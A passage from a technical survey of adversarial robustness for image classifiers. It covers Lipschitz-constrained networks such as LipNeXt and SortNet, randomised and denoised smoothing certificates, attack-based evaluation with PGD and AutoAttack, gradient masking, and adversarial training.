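An ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues sort the remedies by where they act. A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity brings the matrix W close to orthogonal but gives no strict limit. A second option is to compute W from free parameters θ with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 × 2 matrix, this gives a rotation, and training adjusts its angle. But training has to evaluate the formula and differentiate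 through it at every step. The third option is to change the optimiser so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) takes this last option. Its update multiplies W by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A. When A is small enough, I + A + A²/2 approximates exp(A) well and takes little computation. The approximation errors accumulate slowly, so the method replaces every W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training images.

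An image network must also combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually through convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that, when the image wraps around at its edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly change its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

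LipNeXt does not use attention, the mechanism at the centre of transformers. Brau and colleagues explain that ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny margins, so training must also increase them. A common loss subtracts an offset of √2 ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, which encourages the margin that a certificate at radius ε requires.

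### LipNeXt on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two ℓ2 radii in the table. A radius of 36/255 allows a single pixel value to change by 36 brightness steps, while a radius of 1 allows 1,000 values to change by about 8 steps each. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz networks.

| Network | Weights | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
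|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet, with extra generated images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is eight points higher than LiResNet's. At 36/255, the larger LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained on generated images, although it has more than 20 times as many weights. LipNeXt's ImageNet training used no generated images, so its results might improve with them. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 per cent to certified accuracy.

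Larger networks still achieve higher certified accuracy, mainly through added width. Widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent on 400 of the ImageNet classes. Doubling the depth of a narrower version from 64 to 128 layers left certified accuracy at about 27 per cent.

### Why limited sensitivity restricts what a network can represent

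Even the two-billion-weight LipNeXt misclassifies 43 per cent of unaltered ImageNet pictures. One reason Lipschitz networks lose accuracy is that the limit on each layer can rule out functions whose own Lipschitz constant is 1, such as the absolute value |x|. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the input weights (1, −1) and the output weights (1, 1) both have length √2. Scaling both to length 1 reduces the output to |x|/2. At any x, one of the ReLUs is off, so the network uses only half of the permitted sensitivity.

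A different activation solves this problem. MinMax sorts a pair of numbers, larger first, which preserves the pair's length. LipNeXt applies the absolute value to three quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Brau and colleagues report a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. It is unknown whether this holds for several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

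The restriction is more severe in ℓ∞ distance, where a layer is 1-Lipschitz only if the absolute values of each unit's weights sum to at most 1. Suppose a network must tell a blank picture from d pictures that each have one white pixel. Any two of these pictures are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart, so a radius of ½ is possible in principle.

Whitening pixel i moves a first-layer unit by at most the size of its weight on that pixel. Over all d pixels, these movements total at most 1. Each later layer takes weighted sums of them, with weights whose sizes also total at most 1, so the movements of each class score total at most 1 too. The margin is the difference of two scores, so its movements total at most 2, and at least one pixel changes it by no more than 2/d. Whitening that pixel changes the correct answer, so the margin must change sign. The picture before or after whitening therefore has a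 margin of at most 1/d and a certified radius of at most 1/(2d), which is about 0.0006 for a picture of 784 pixels.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove this limit for every non-constant rule that depends only on how many pixels are white. It holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on one unit at a time. Their own network, SortNet, avoids the limit by sorting. Each unit adds adjustable offsets b to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum:

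$$z = w^\top \mathrm{sort}(|x + b|), \qquad \lVert w \rVert_1 \leq 1$$

Sorting never increases the ℓ∞ distance between two lists. With all the weight on the first sorted entry and no offsets, the unit returns the largest pixel value, which rises from 0 to 1 when any pixel turns white. In practice, SortNet multiplies the weight by a constant factor ρ at each successive position. Training can then avoid the slow sort by dropping each input with probability ρ and taking the maximum of the rest, which on average gives the same result as sorting.

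On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, SortNet reaches 54.84 per cent ordinary accuracy and 40.39 per cent certified accuracy. AD-CERT, the best of the ReLU networks in the last section, certifies 35.84 per cent at that radius and needs a complete verifier, while SortNet needs only one prediction per image. At 2/255, AD-CERT certifies more than SortNet, 65.08 per cent compared with 56.94.

### Randomised smoothing

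Randomised smoothing puts no limit on the network. It starts from any classifier f, the base classifier, and defines a smoothed classifier g, which outputs the class that f is most likely to return when the input carries Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(x + \eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each input value receives its own random amount of noise, with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f returns class A with probability at least p, where p is above ½, then g returns A for every input closer to x than

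$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A standard normal variable is below 2.33 with probability 0.99, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, a probability of 0.99 gives 1.16, and a probability of 0.999 gives 1.55.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would be worst for the defender. Suppose the attacker adds a change δ to the input, which moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. We know only that f returns A with probability at least p around x, and we want the lowest possible probability of A around x + δ. The worst f returns A where the original noise is most likely relative to the shifted noise, because these regions use up the required probability p while contributing as little as possible after the shift. The ratio of the two likelihoods depends only on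 the position along the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift brings the centre closer to this boundary by the length of δ, so

$$\Pr\big[f(x + \delta + \eta) = A\big] \;\geq\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The right-hand side is above ½ exactly when δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, an attacker who moves the input by 0.5 cannot reduce the probability of class A below about 0.91.

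If f is this flat classifier, an attacker can change g's prediction just beyond R, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. The true radius for a real network may be larger.

The result is closely related to the Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in the input, for any base classifier. Dividing its value by 1/σ gives R. Noise thus limits the sensitivity of g without constraining the weights of f.

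The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, but larger pictures tolerate more noise. For example, averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture with a quarter of the noise, so an object remains recognisable at a higher σ.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common class as the candidate.
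2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for p from this count, using a method whose limit exceeds the true p with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
4. If the limit is above ½, return the candidate and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new samples because the first 100 may favour the candidate by luck. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, the lower limit is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.14 instead of the 1.16 given by the observed share of 0.99.

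The number of samples also caps the certified radius. A class with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so after a unanimous vote the lower limit on p is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this limit is 0.99993, and the largest certified radius is 3.81σ. The cap rises slowly as n grows, as the table shows.

| Unanimous votes | Largest certifiable radius, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
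| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

A higher σ raises the cap proportionally but also hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on 500 ImageNet images, using a 50-layer residual network as the base classifier.

| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 44% | 19% |
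| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

(The original table lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2. That must be a slip, because 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 1.91 at that noise level.)

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one trained without noisy pictures will rarely give consistent predictions on them, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy copies. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, reports the effect of such training on language models that label network traffic as harmless or malicious. On two datasets, certified accuracy was between 14 and 57 per cent without noise in training and between 68 and 100 per cent with it.

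Because every vote requires a call to a language model, Li used only 200 samples per input. At σ = 0.25, 200 samples can certify a radius of at most 0.46, even if the vote is unanimous. The lowest median radius Li reports is about 0.45, so the number of samples was probably the main limit on many of those certificates.

### What each guarantee promises

A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic. Apart from rounding errors, it proves that the network itself gives the same answer everywhere within the radius.

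A smoothing certificate can be false if the random samples happen to be unrepresentative, which occurs with probability at most α. At α = 0.001, a user who runs the procedure on 10,000 inputs should expect at most ten false certificates. Hu and colleagues argue that even this rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it requires many more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated. With 100,000 unanimous votes and σ = 0.5, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 1.91 to 1.82, and doubling the number of samples restores it. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on α.

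The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to f, so it is lost if the deployed system runs f on the plain picture. The system must instead add noise and take a vote on every input, though a prediction needs far fewer samples than a certificate. With 100 samples, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction. Their procedure abstains when the two leading classes are too close, which keeps the probability of returning a class other than g's to at most 0.001. It abstained on 12 per cent of the pictures with 100 samples, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000.

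An attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius, which may leave the correct class with barely more than half of the votes. In that case g is still correct, but the procedure usually abstains. Where a missing answer is as harmful as a wrong one, the system needs a certificate that guarantees the correct class well over half of the votes.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. At that speed, the 500 test pictures take about 15 hours, and all 50,000 validation pictures would take 64 days. LipNeXt, by contrast, certifies each picture with a single prediction.

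Smoothing is still well ahead in certified accuracy. At radius 1, the smoothed network of 2019 certified 37 per cent of its test pictures, compared with 22.4 per cent for the LipNeXt with two billion weights. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt certifies 41.2 per cent, while the smoothed network with σ = 0.25 must certify at least 49 per cent, because it certifies that many at the larger radius of 0.5. Both gaps are larger than the margin of error for a sample of 500 pictures, which is about four points.

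### Removing the noise first

Denoised smoothing works with a classifier that was never trained on noisy inputs. A denoising model first cleans each noisy copy, and the classifier then labels the result. The theorem holds for any f, so it covers the denoiser and the classifier together as a single base classifier.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are well suited to this. They are trained on mixtures of the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, with a between 0 and 1. Multiplying a noisy copy x + η by √a gives a mixture of this form if a = 1/(1 + σ²), with σ measured on the diffusion model's own pixel scale. The model can then estimate the clean image in one step.

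Carlini and colleagues introduced this method in 2022. Their ImageNet set-up, which *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) repeats, combines a publicly available diffusion model with BEiT-large, a transformer that correctly classifies 88.6 per cent of unaltered validation images. They reported a certified accuracy of 71 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49 per cent for the smoothed network of 2019.

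The denoiser misestimates the added noise, so the cleaned images differ systematically from those the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (September 2025) trains the classifier on adversarially chosen errors of this kind so that it can withstand them. The paper reports the highest certified accuracy up to that point for ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The extra training makes the method less convenient than using a classifier as it is.

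A certificate with 100,000 samples now requires 100,000 passes through both the diffusion model and the classifier. Both are much larger than the 50-layer network of 2019, so on the same hardware a certificate would take considerably longer than 110 seconds. Researchers therefore test on few images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* uses 250 from ImageNet, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small differences between such methods are weak evidence that one is better.

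### Choosing between the approaches

The choice of method depends first on which norm limits the attacker's changes. LipNeXt and Gaussian smoothing give ℓ2 certificates, which cover only very small ℓ∞ changes to a large image. For ℓ2 attacks, the choice between them depends mainly on whether the user can train a new network and how much computation is available for each input.

| Attacker | Classifier | Computation per certificate | Method |
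|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, about 2/255 | small network, trained for the purpose | up to several minutes | certified training with branch and bound |
| ℓ∞, about 8/255 | small network, trained for the purpose | one prediction | SortNet |
| ℓ2 | new network without attention, up to billions of weights | one prediction | Lipschitz network such as LipNeXt |
| ℓ2 | any classifier that can train on noisy inputs | about 100,000 predictions | randomised smoothing |
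| ℓ2 | existing image classifier, no retraining | about 100,000 predictions, each with a denoising step | denoised smoothing |
| ℓ2 | model with expensive calls, such as a language model | a few hundred predictions | smoothing, with radii up to about 1.8σ |

For smoothing, the target radius also determines the noise level σ. With 100,000 samples, σ must be more than about a quarter of the radius, or even a unanimous vote cannot certify that radius. In the 2019 ImageNet results, the best σ was between a third and a half of the radius.

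## Measuring robustness by attack

An attack can settle a test point that a verifier leaves undecided, but only by showing that the point is not robust. Anyone can check a successful attack by confirming that the altered picture lies within the permitted ball and running the network on it once.

A failed attack doesn't show whether a test point is robust, and even a thousand failures don't prove that it is, because they may all have the same cause. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

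### From one gradient step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

A single gradient step finds the worst change for a linear classifier, but in a deep network the gradient varies along the step, so this method can miss adversarial examples.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

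$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here η is the step size, and the projection Π moves each pixel to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attack follows the gradient itself instead of its signs.

The step size has to suit the number of steps. With ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255, eight steps can take a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. With smaller steps the attack may not get far enough, and with steps that are too large it may repeatedly overshoot the best point.

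The starting point matters too, as a version of the two-ReLU network shows:

$$m(x) = 0.45 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The gradient at the input (−0.1, 0) is again zero, so with a radius of 0.35, FGSM leaves the input unchanged and PGD started from the original input never moves. A random start at (0.1, 0.2) switches the first ReLU on. A single step of 0.1 from there reaches (0.2, 0.3), where the margin is −0.05.

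Both ReLUs are off in about 39 per cent of this ball, and a random start there fails. Every other start succeeds, so five random starts all fail only about one time in a hundred. For a real network, the share of starts that fail is unknown, so the number of failed restarts does not give a probability that the point is safe.

### AutoAttack

An evaluator who chooses the steps and restarts badly overestimates the defence's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, two of which use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size.

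APGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. When both attacks maximised cross-entropy, the best standard form of PGD reduced average accuracy over 43 networks to 54.8 per cent, and APGD reduced it to 54.0 per cent. With a different loss, APGD reduced it to 48.5 per cent.

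The trouble with cross-entropy is that its gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 1.1 and its designer multiplies all scores by 100. No prediction changes, but the wrong class now has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is zero as well and PGD cannot move. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

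$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{m(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)}$$

If the correct class scores 7.1 and the other two score 5.0 and 2.9, the DLR loss is −2.1/4.2 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5.

The last column of the table shows each component's worst result on the 49 networks without random parts that Croce and Hein tested. It gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between a network's accuracy under that component and its accuracy under whichever single component lowered it most.

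| Component | How it searches | What it adds | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 gradient steps | works well on networks with random parts | 89 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | unaffected by the scale of the scores | 12 |
| FAB, targeted | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes, seeking the smallest change that alters the label | does not depend on maximising a loss within the ball | 59 |
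| Square Attack | 5,000 queries with random changes, keeping those that help | needs only the scores, not gradients | 70 |

Each of AutoAttack's four attacks except targeted DLR failed badly on at least one network, but they never all failed on the same one. AutoAttack counts a point as broken if any of the four breaks it. On 48 of the 49 networks, this gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and on 13 of them it was more than ten points lower. On the remaining network, the original evaluation used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps and gave an accuracy of 52.81 per cent, compared with AutoAttack's 52.84.

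A certificate can show how much an attack may have missed. One of the MNIST networks had a proven accuracy of at least 93.32 per cent at radius 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96 per cent. Therefore, at most 0.64 per cent of the digits can have adversarial examples that AutoAttack did not find. This check is not available for most networks.

### How much the number depends on the attack

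*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares methods that speed up adversarial training, mostly by using one gradient step per image instead of several. All its CIFAR-10 networks have the same 18-layer design. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, used the same code and settings to test their own method, ℓp-FGSM, which adapts the shape of the single training step to the gradient. The table gives average accuracies over three training runs at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

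| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.35% | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% |
| SSAT (one step) | 84.80% | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% |
| ℓp-FGSM (one step) | 82.18% | 52.84% | 51.97% | 46.77% |

SSAT looks five points more robust than PGD training under 50-step PGD, but it is six points less robust under AutoAttack. Raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 would not have revealed the problem, because it lowered SSAT's accuracy by only about one point. When accuracy stops falling as the steps increase, the same attack can lower it little further, but a different attack may still lower it much more.

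Mehouachi and Jabari also tested ℓp-FGSM on a larger, 28-layer network. Accuracy was 51.31 per cent under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, and 42.43 per cent under AutoAttack. Part of this nine-point gap may come from differences between training runs, because accuracy on unaltered images also differs between the two tests (81.67 and 79.81 per cent). The gap is about five points in the table above, where both attacks ran on the same networks.

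### Gradient masking and its signs

When a network scores well only because the attack was weak, the usual cause is gradient masking. Sharp curvature around the training points, very large output values, rounding steps and random components can all produce it.

Training on FGSM attacks can by itself produce masking. At a radius of 8/255, Mehouachi and Jabari's FGSM-trained network classified 84.89 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0.00 per cent under AutoAttack. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist the single-step attack used in training but remains vulnerable to multi-step attacks. The failure sets in abruptly and depends on the radius. At 2/255, the same kind of training gave 74.72 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack.

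The next table shows four of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of about 8/255. The first had ordinary adversarial training, and A, B and C are other published defences. Each figure is the percentage of test images the network still classified correctly.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
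| A | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| B | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| C | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks agree within half a point, and Square Attack, which has less information, does worse. On A and C, cross-entropy gradients are almost useless. Croce and Hein confirmed the cause for C by dividing its scores by a constant, which made ordinary PGD far more effective.

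On network B, a black-box attack beats the white-box ones, which is another sign of masking. A white-box attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs. Extra information should not make an attack weaker, so the gradients on B must be misleading. A small gap is weaker evidence, since Square Attack was also the strongest component on MNIST, where it beat the gradient attacks by about two points even on a standard adversarially trained network.

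Results are also suspicious if FGSM breaks more points than PGD. PGD searches the same ball with more gradient information, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, the gradients near the image are probably misleading, and FGSM's single long step jumps past that region. Croce and Hein saw something similar with step sizes. Plain PGD beat APGD mostly on networks with masked gradients, and in those cases its best step size was the extreme value of 2ε.

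Another test is to keep increasing the radius. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so a classifier can be right on at most 10 per cent of a test set with ten equally common classes. At a radius of 1, the attacker can replace the picture with any other, so accuracy must be zero. If the measured accuracy stays above these limits, the attack is failing on points that are certainly vulnerable.

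An evaluator can also create adversarial examples on a different network, such as one trained without the defence, and test them on the defended network. If these examples succeed where direct attacks fail, the defence has hidden adversarial examples from gradient searches without removing them.

None of these tests can clear a defence, because each detects only one way in which an attack can fail.

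### Attacking the whole system

Many defences add a component to the classifier, such as a filter that cleans the picture or a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Attacking the classifier alone is then a poor test of the full system. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence. The attacker treats everything between the input picture and the final answer as a single function and looks for the part that makes standard attacks fail.

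Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before classification. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient through it is zero and PGD makes no progress. The attacker can use the real rounding to compute the scores but compute the gradient as if rounding left the picture unchanged. This gradient is only approximate, but it is often good enough, and the attacker checks every success on the real system. If there is a detector, the attack must also lower the detector's score, since a misclassified picture doesn't help the attacker if it is rejected.

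If a defence adds fresh random noise to each input, a gradient computed from a single draw of the noise may point in a poor direction. For such defences, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation. They also modify Square Attack to keep a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. They leave out FAB because it stops at or just beyond the decision boundary, where a slightly different draw can restore the correct label. These attacks reduced the accuracy of one randomised defence from a published 52.8 per cent to 26.3 per cent.

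AutoAttack does not replace this work, because no fixed procedure can cover every filter or detector. Croce and Hein describe it as a minimal test for any new defence and do not claim that it is the ultimate attack. But an adaptive attack depends on the skill and effort of its designer, and the inventors of a defence have little incentive to break it.

### Is the standard benchmark representative?

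RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack, and its best-known test is CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that this test reveals little about practical security because its changes to images are too easy to detect. Their detector measures the strength of each spatial frequency in an image and passes the results to a simple classifier. On CIFAR-10, one version missed none of the images altered by AutoAttack, but it missed 53 per cent of those altered by DeepFool and 43 per cent of those altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack. Both of these attacks look for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. AutoAttack's changes remained easy to detect at higher resolutions, so Lorenz and colleagues also doubt that results on CIFAR-10 carry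 over to larger images.

All the attacks targeted the classifier alone, so the experiment was not an adaptive evaluation and does not show that the detector would stop an attacker who knew about it. The detector also raised false alarms. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures, the published scores imply that the detector flagged about 8 per cent of the unaltered ones.

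The network also favoured DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. It had no robust training, so they could fool it with tiny changes, while APGD can use the full 8/255. AutoAttack passes a picture to its next component only if the earlier ones have failed. Plain PGD already fooled this network on over 99 per cent of the pictures, so the three components after the first probably received almost no pictures. On a robust network, the smallest successful changes are larger and may be easier to detect.

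The benchmark tests whether a classifier has adversarial examples within a stated ball, and adding a detector does not change whether they exist. The doubt about larger images is harder to dismiss, because an accuracy measured on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 applies only to that dataset and radius. A claim about street photographs needs a separate test.

### What a credible evaluation reports

A reader can judge an attacked accuracy only with enough detail to repeat the attack and see what it left out.

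| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and radius | ℓ∞, 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1 | defines which changes count |
| Attack settings | standard AutoAttack, plus PGD with 50 steps of 2/255 and ten random starts | "PGD" alone can mean a weak attack or a strong one |
| Number of points | all 10,000 test images | with 1,000 images, the margin of error is about three points |
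| Training runs | three, with the spread | a method may fail on some runs only |
| Signs of masking | accuracy at rising radii, black-box and transfer results | shows whether the gradients were useful |
| Adaptive attempts | each part of the system attacked, and how | standard attacks may not suit the defence |
| Final accuracy | share of points that survived every attack | different attacks break different points |

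Robustness can vary far more between training runs than ordinary accuracy does. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a one-step method, ELLE, averaged 32.46 per cent under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs, so at least one network must have been much weaker than the others.

The final accuracy has to count a test point as correct only if it withstands every attack. On network B, the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 20.44 per cent and all four together reduced it to 18.50, because some images withstood Square Attack but not another component. The combined figure should include the adaptive attacks and every restart.

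Choosing a network by its score on the final attack can also inflate that score. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) tried to limit this by using 40-step PGD to decide when to stop training and keeping AutoAttack for the final measurement. However, their PGD checks used part of the test set, and images held back from training would be safer.

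Publishing the trained network lets others try attacks its designers did not think of. Croce and Hein asked for the networks behind many published defences, but several authors did not reply or could not supply them.

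## Defences that carry no proof

Most published defences have a measured accuracy under attack but no certificate, and later attacks have reduced many of those accuracies. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Adversarial training is the main exception, because networks trained this way have kept most of their measured robustness.

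A certificate can sometimes be added to a defence that was published without one. Doing this with a verifier requires valid bounds on every step between the input image and the output, while randomised smoothing requires only that the system still be mostly correct on noisy images.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training attacks each training image and adjusts the weights θ so that the network classifies the attacked version correctly:

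$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(x', y) \Big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the training images. PGD searches for the inner maximum and may miss it, so training minimises a lower bound on the true adversarial loss. Suppose an image has a true adversarial loss of 2.0 and PGD finds an input with a loss of 0.9. A training step can cut the loss at that input to 0.3 without changing the loss at the worst input, which stays at 2.0. Even if PGD found the exact maximum for every training image, that would not prove anything about a new image.

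TRADES, a variant from 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

$$L(x, y) + \beta \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x) \,\|\, P(x')\big)$$

P(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL measures the difference between two such lists, as it does in AD-CERT. Suppose in a two-class problem that network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 under attack, while network B gives it 0.6 on both. Under adversarial training, both networks have a loss of 0.51. Under TRADES with β = 1, A's loss is 0.33 and B's is 0.51, so the more accurate network has the lower loss. With β = 5, A's loss rises to 1.24 while B's stays at 0.51, so the more stable network has the lower loss. TRADES also uses PGD to estimate the maximum, so it has no proof either.

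Both methods require a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes nine times as much computation. Debenedetti and colleagues found that TRADES adds 30 per cent to the computation when the attack has one step, but only 8 per cent when it has ten.

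The results have held up well under AutoAttack. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44 per cent, for an early adversarially trained network, to 71 per cent by 2023. Raghunathan and colleagues gave some proof that the robustness is real by using a semidefinite program to certify most of the sampled digits on a small adversarially trained MNIST network, but verifiers usually prove very little for larger networks.

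*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting in adversarial training, where accuracy under attack on the test set peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls significantly as training continues. The usual remedy is to keep the weights from the peak. Faster versions of adversarial training can fail suddenly at larger radii. FreeAT, for example, saves time by using each gradient calculation to update both the weights and the attack. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), networks trained with FreeAT on CIFAR-10 kept 40.23 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 28.04 per cent at 12/255, but 0.00 per cent at 16/255.

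Robust networks are also less accurate than conventionally trained ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the gap remains substantial when both have the same architecture, so differences in architecture do not explain it.

### The best measured accuracy and what limits it

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far more data and larger networks can take adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted the resulting loss to a formula:

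$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

Their best network classifies 93.68 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack at 8/255, almost three points above the previous record. Its training used 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Readers can find the current record on RobustBench, which adds networks as researchers submit them.

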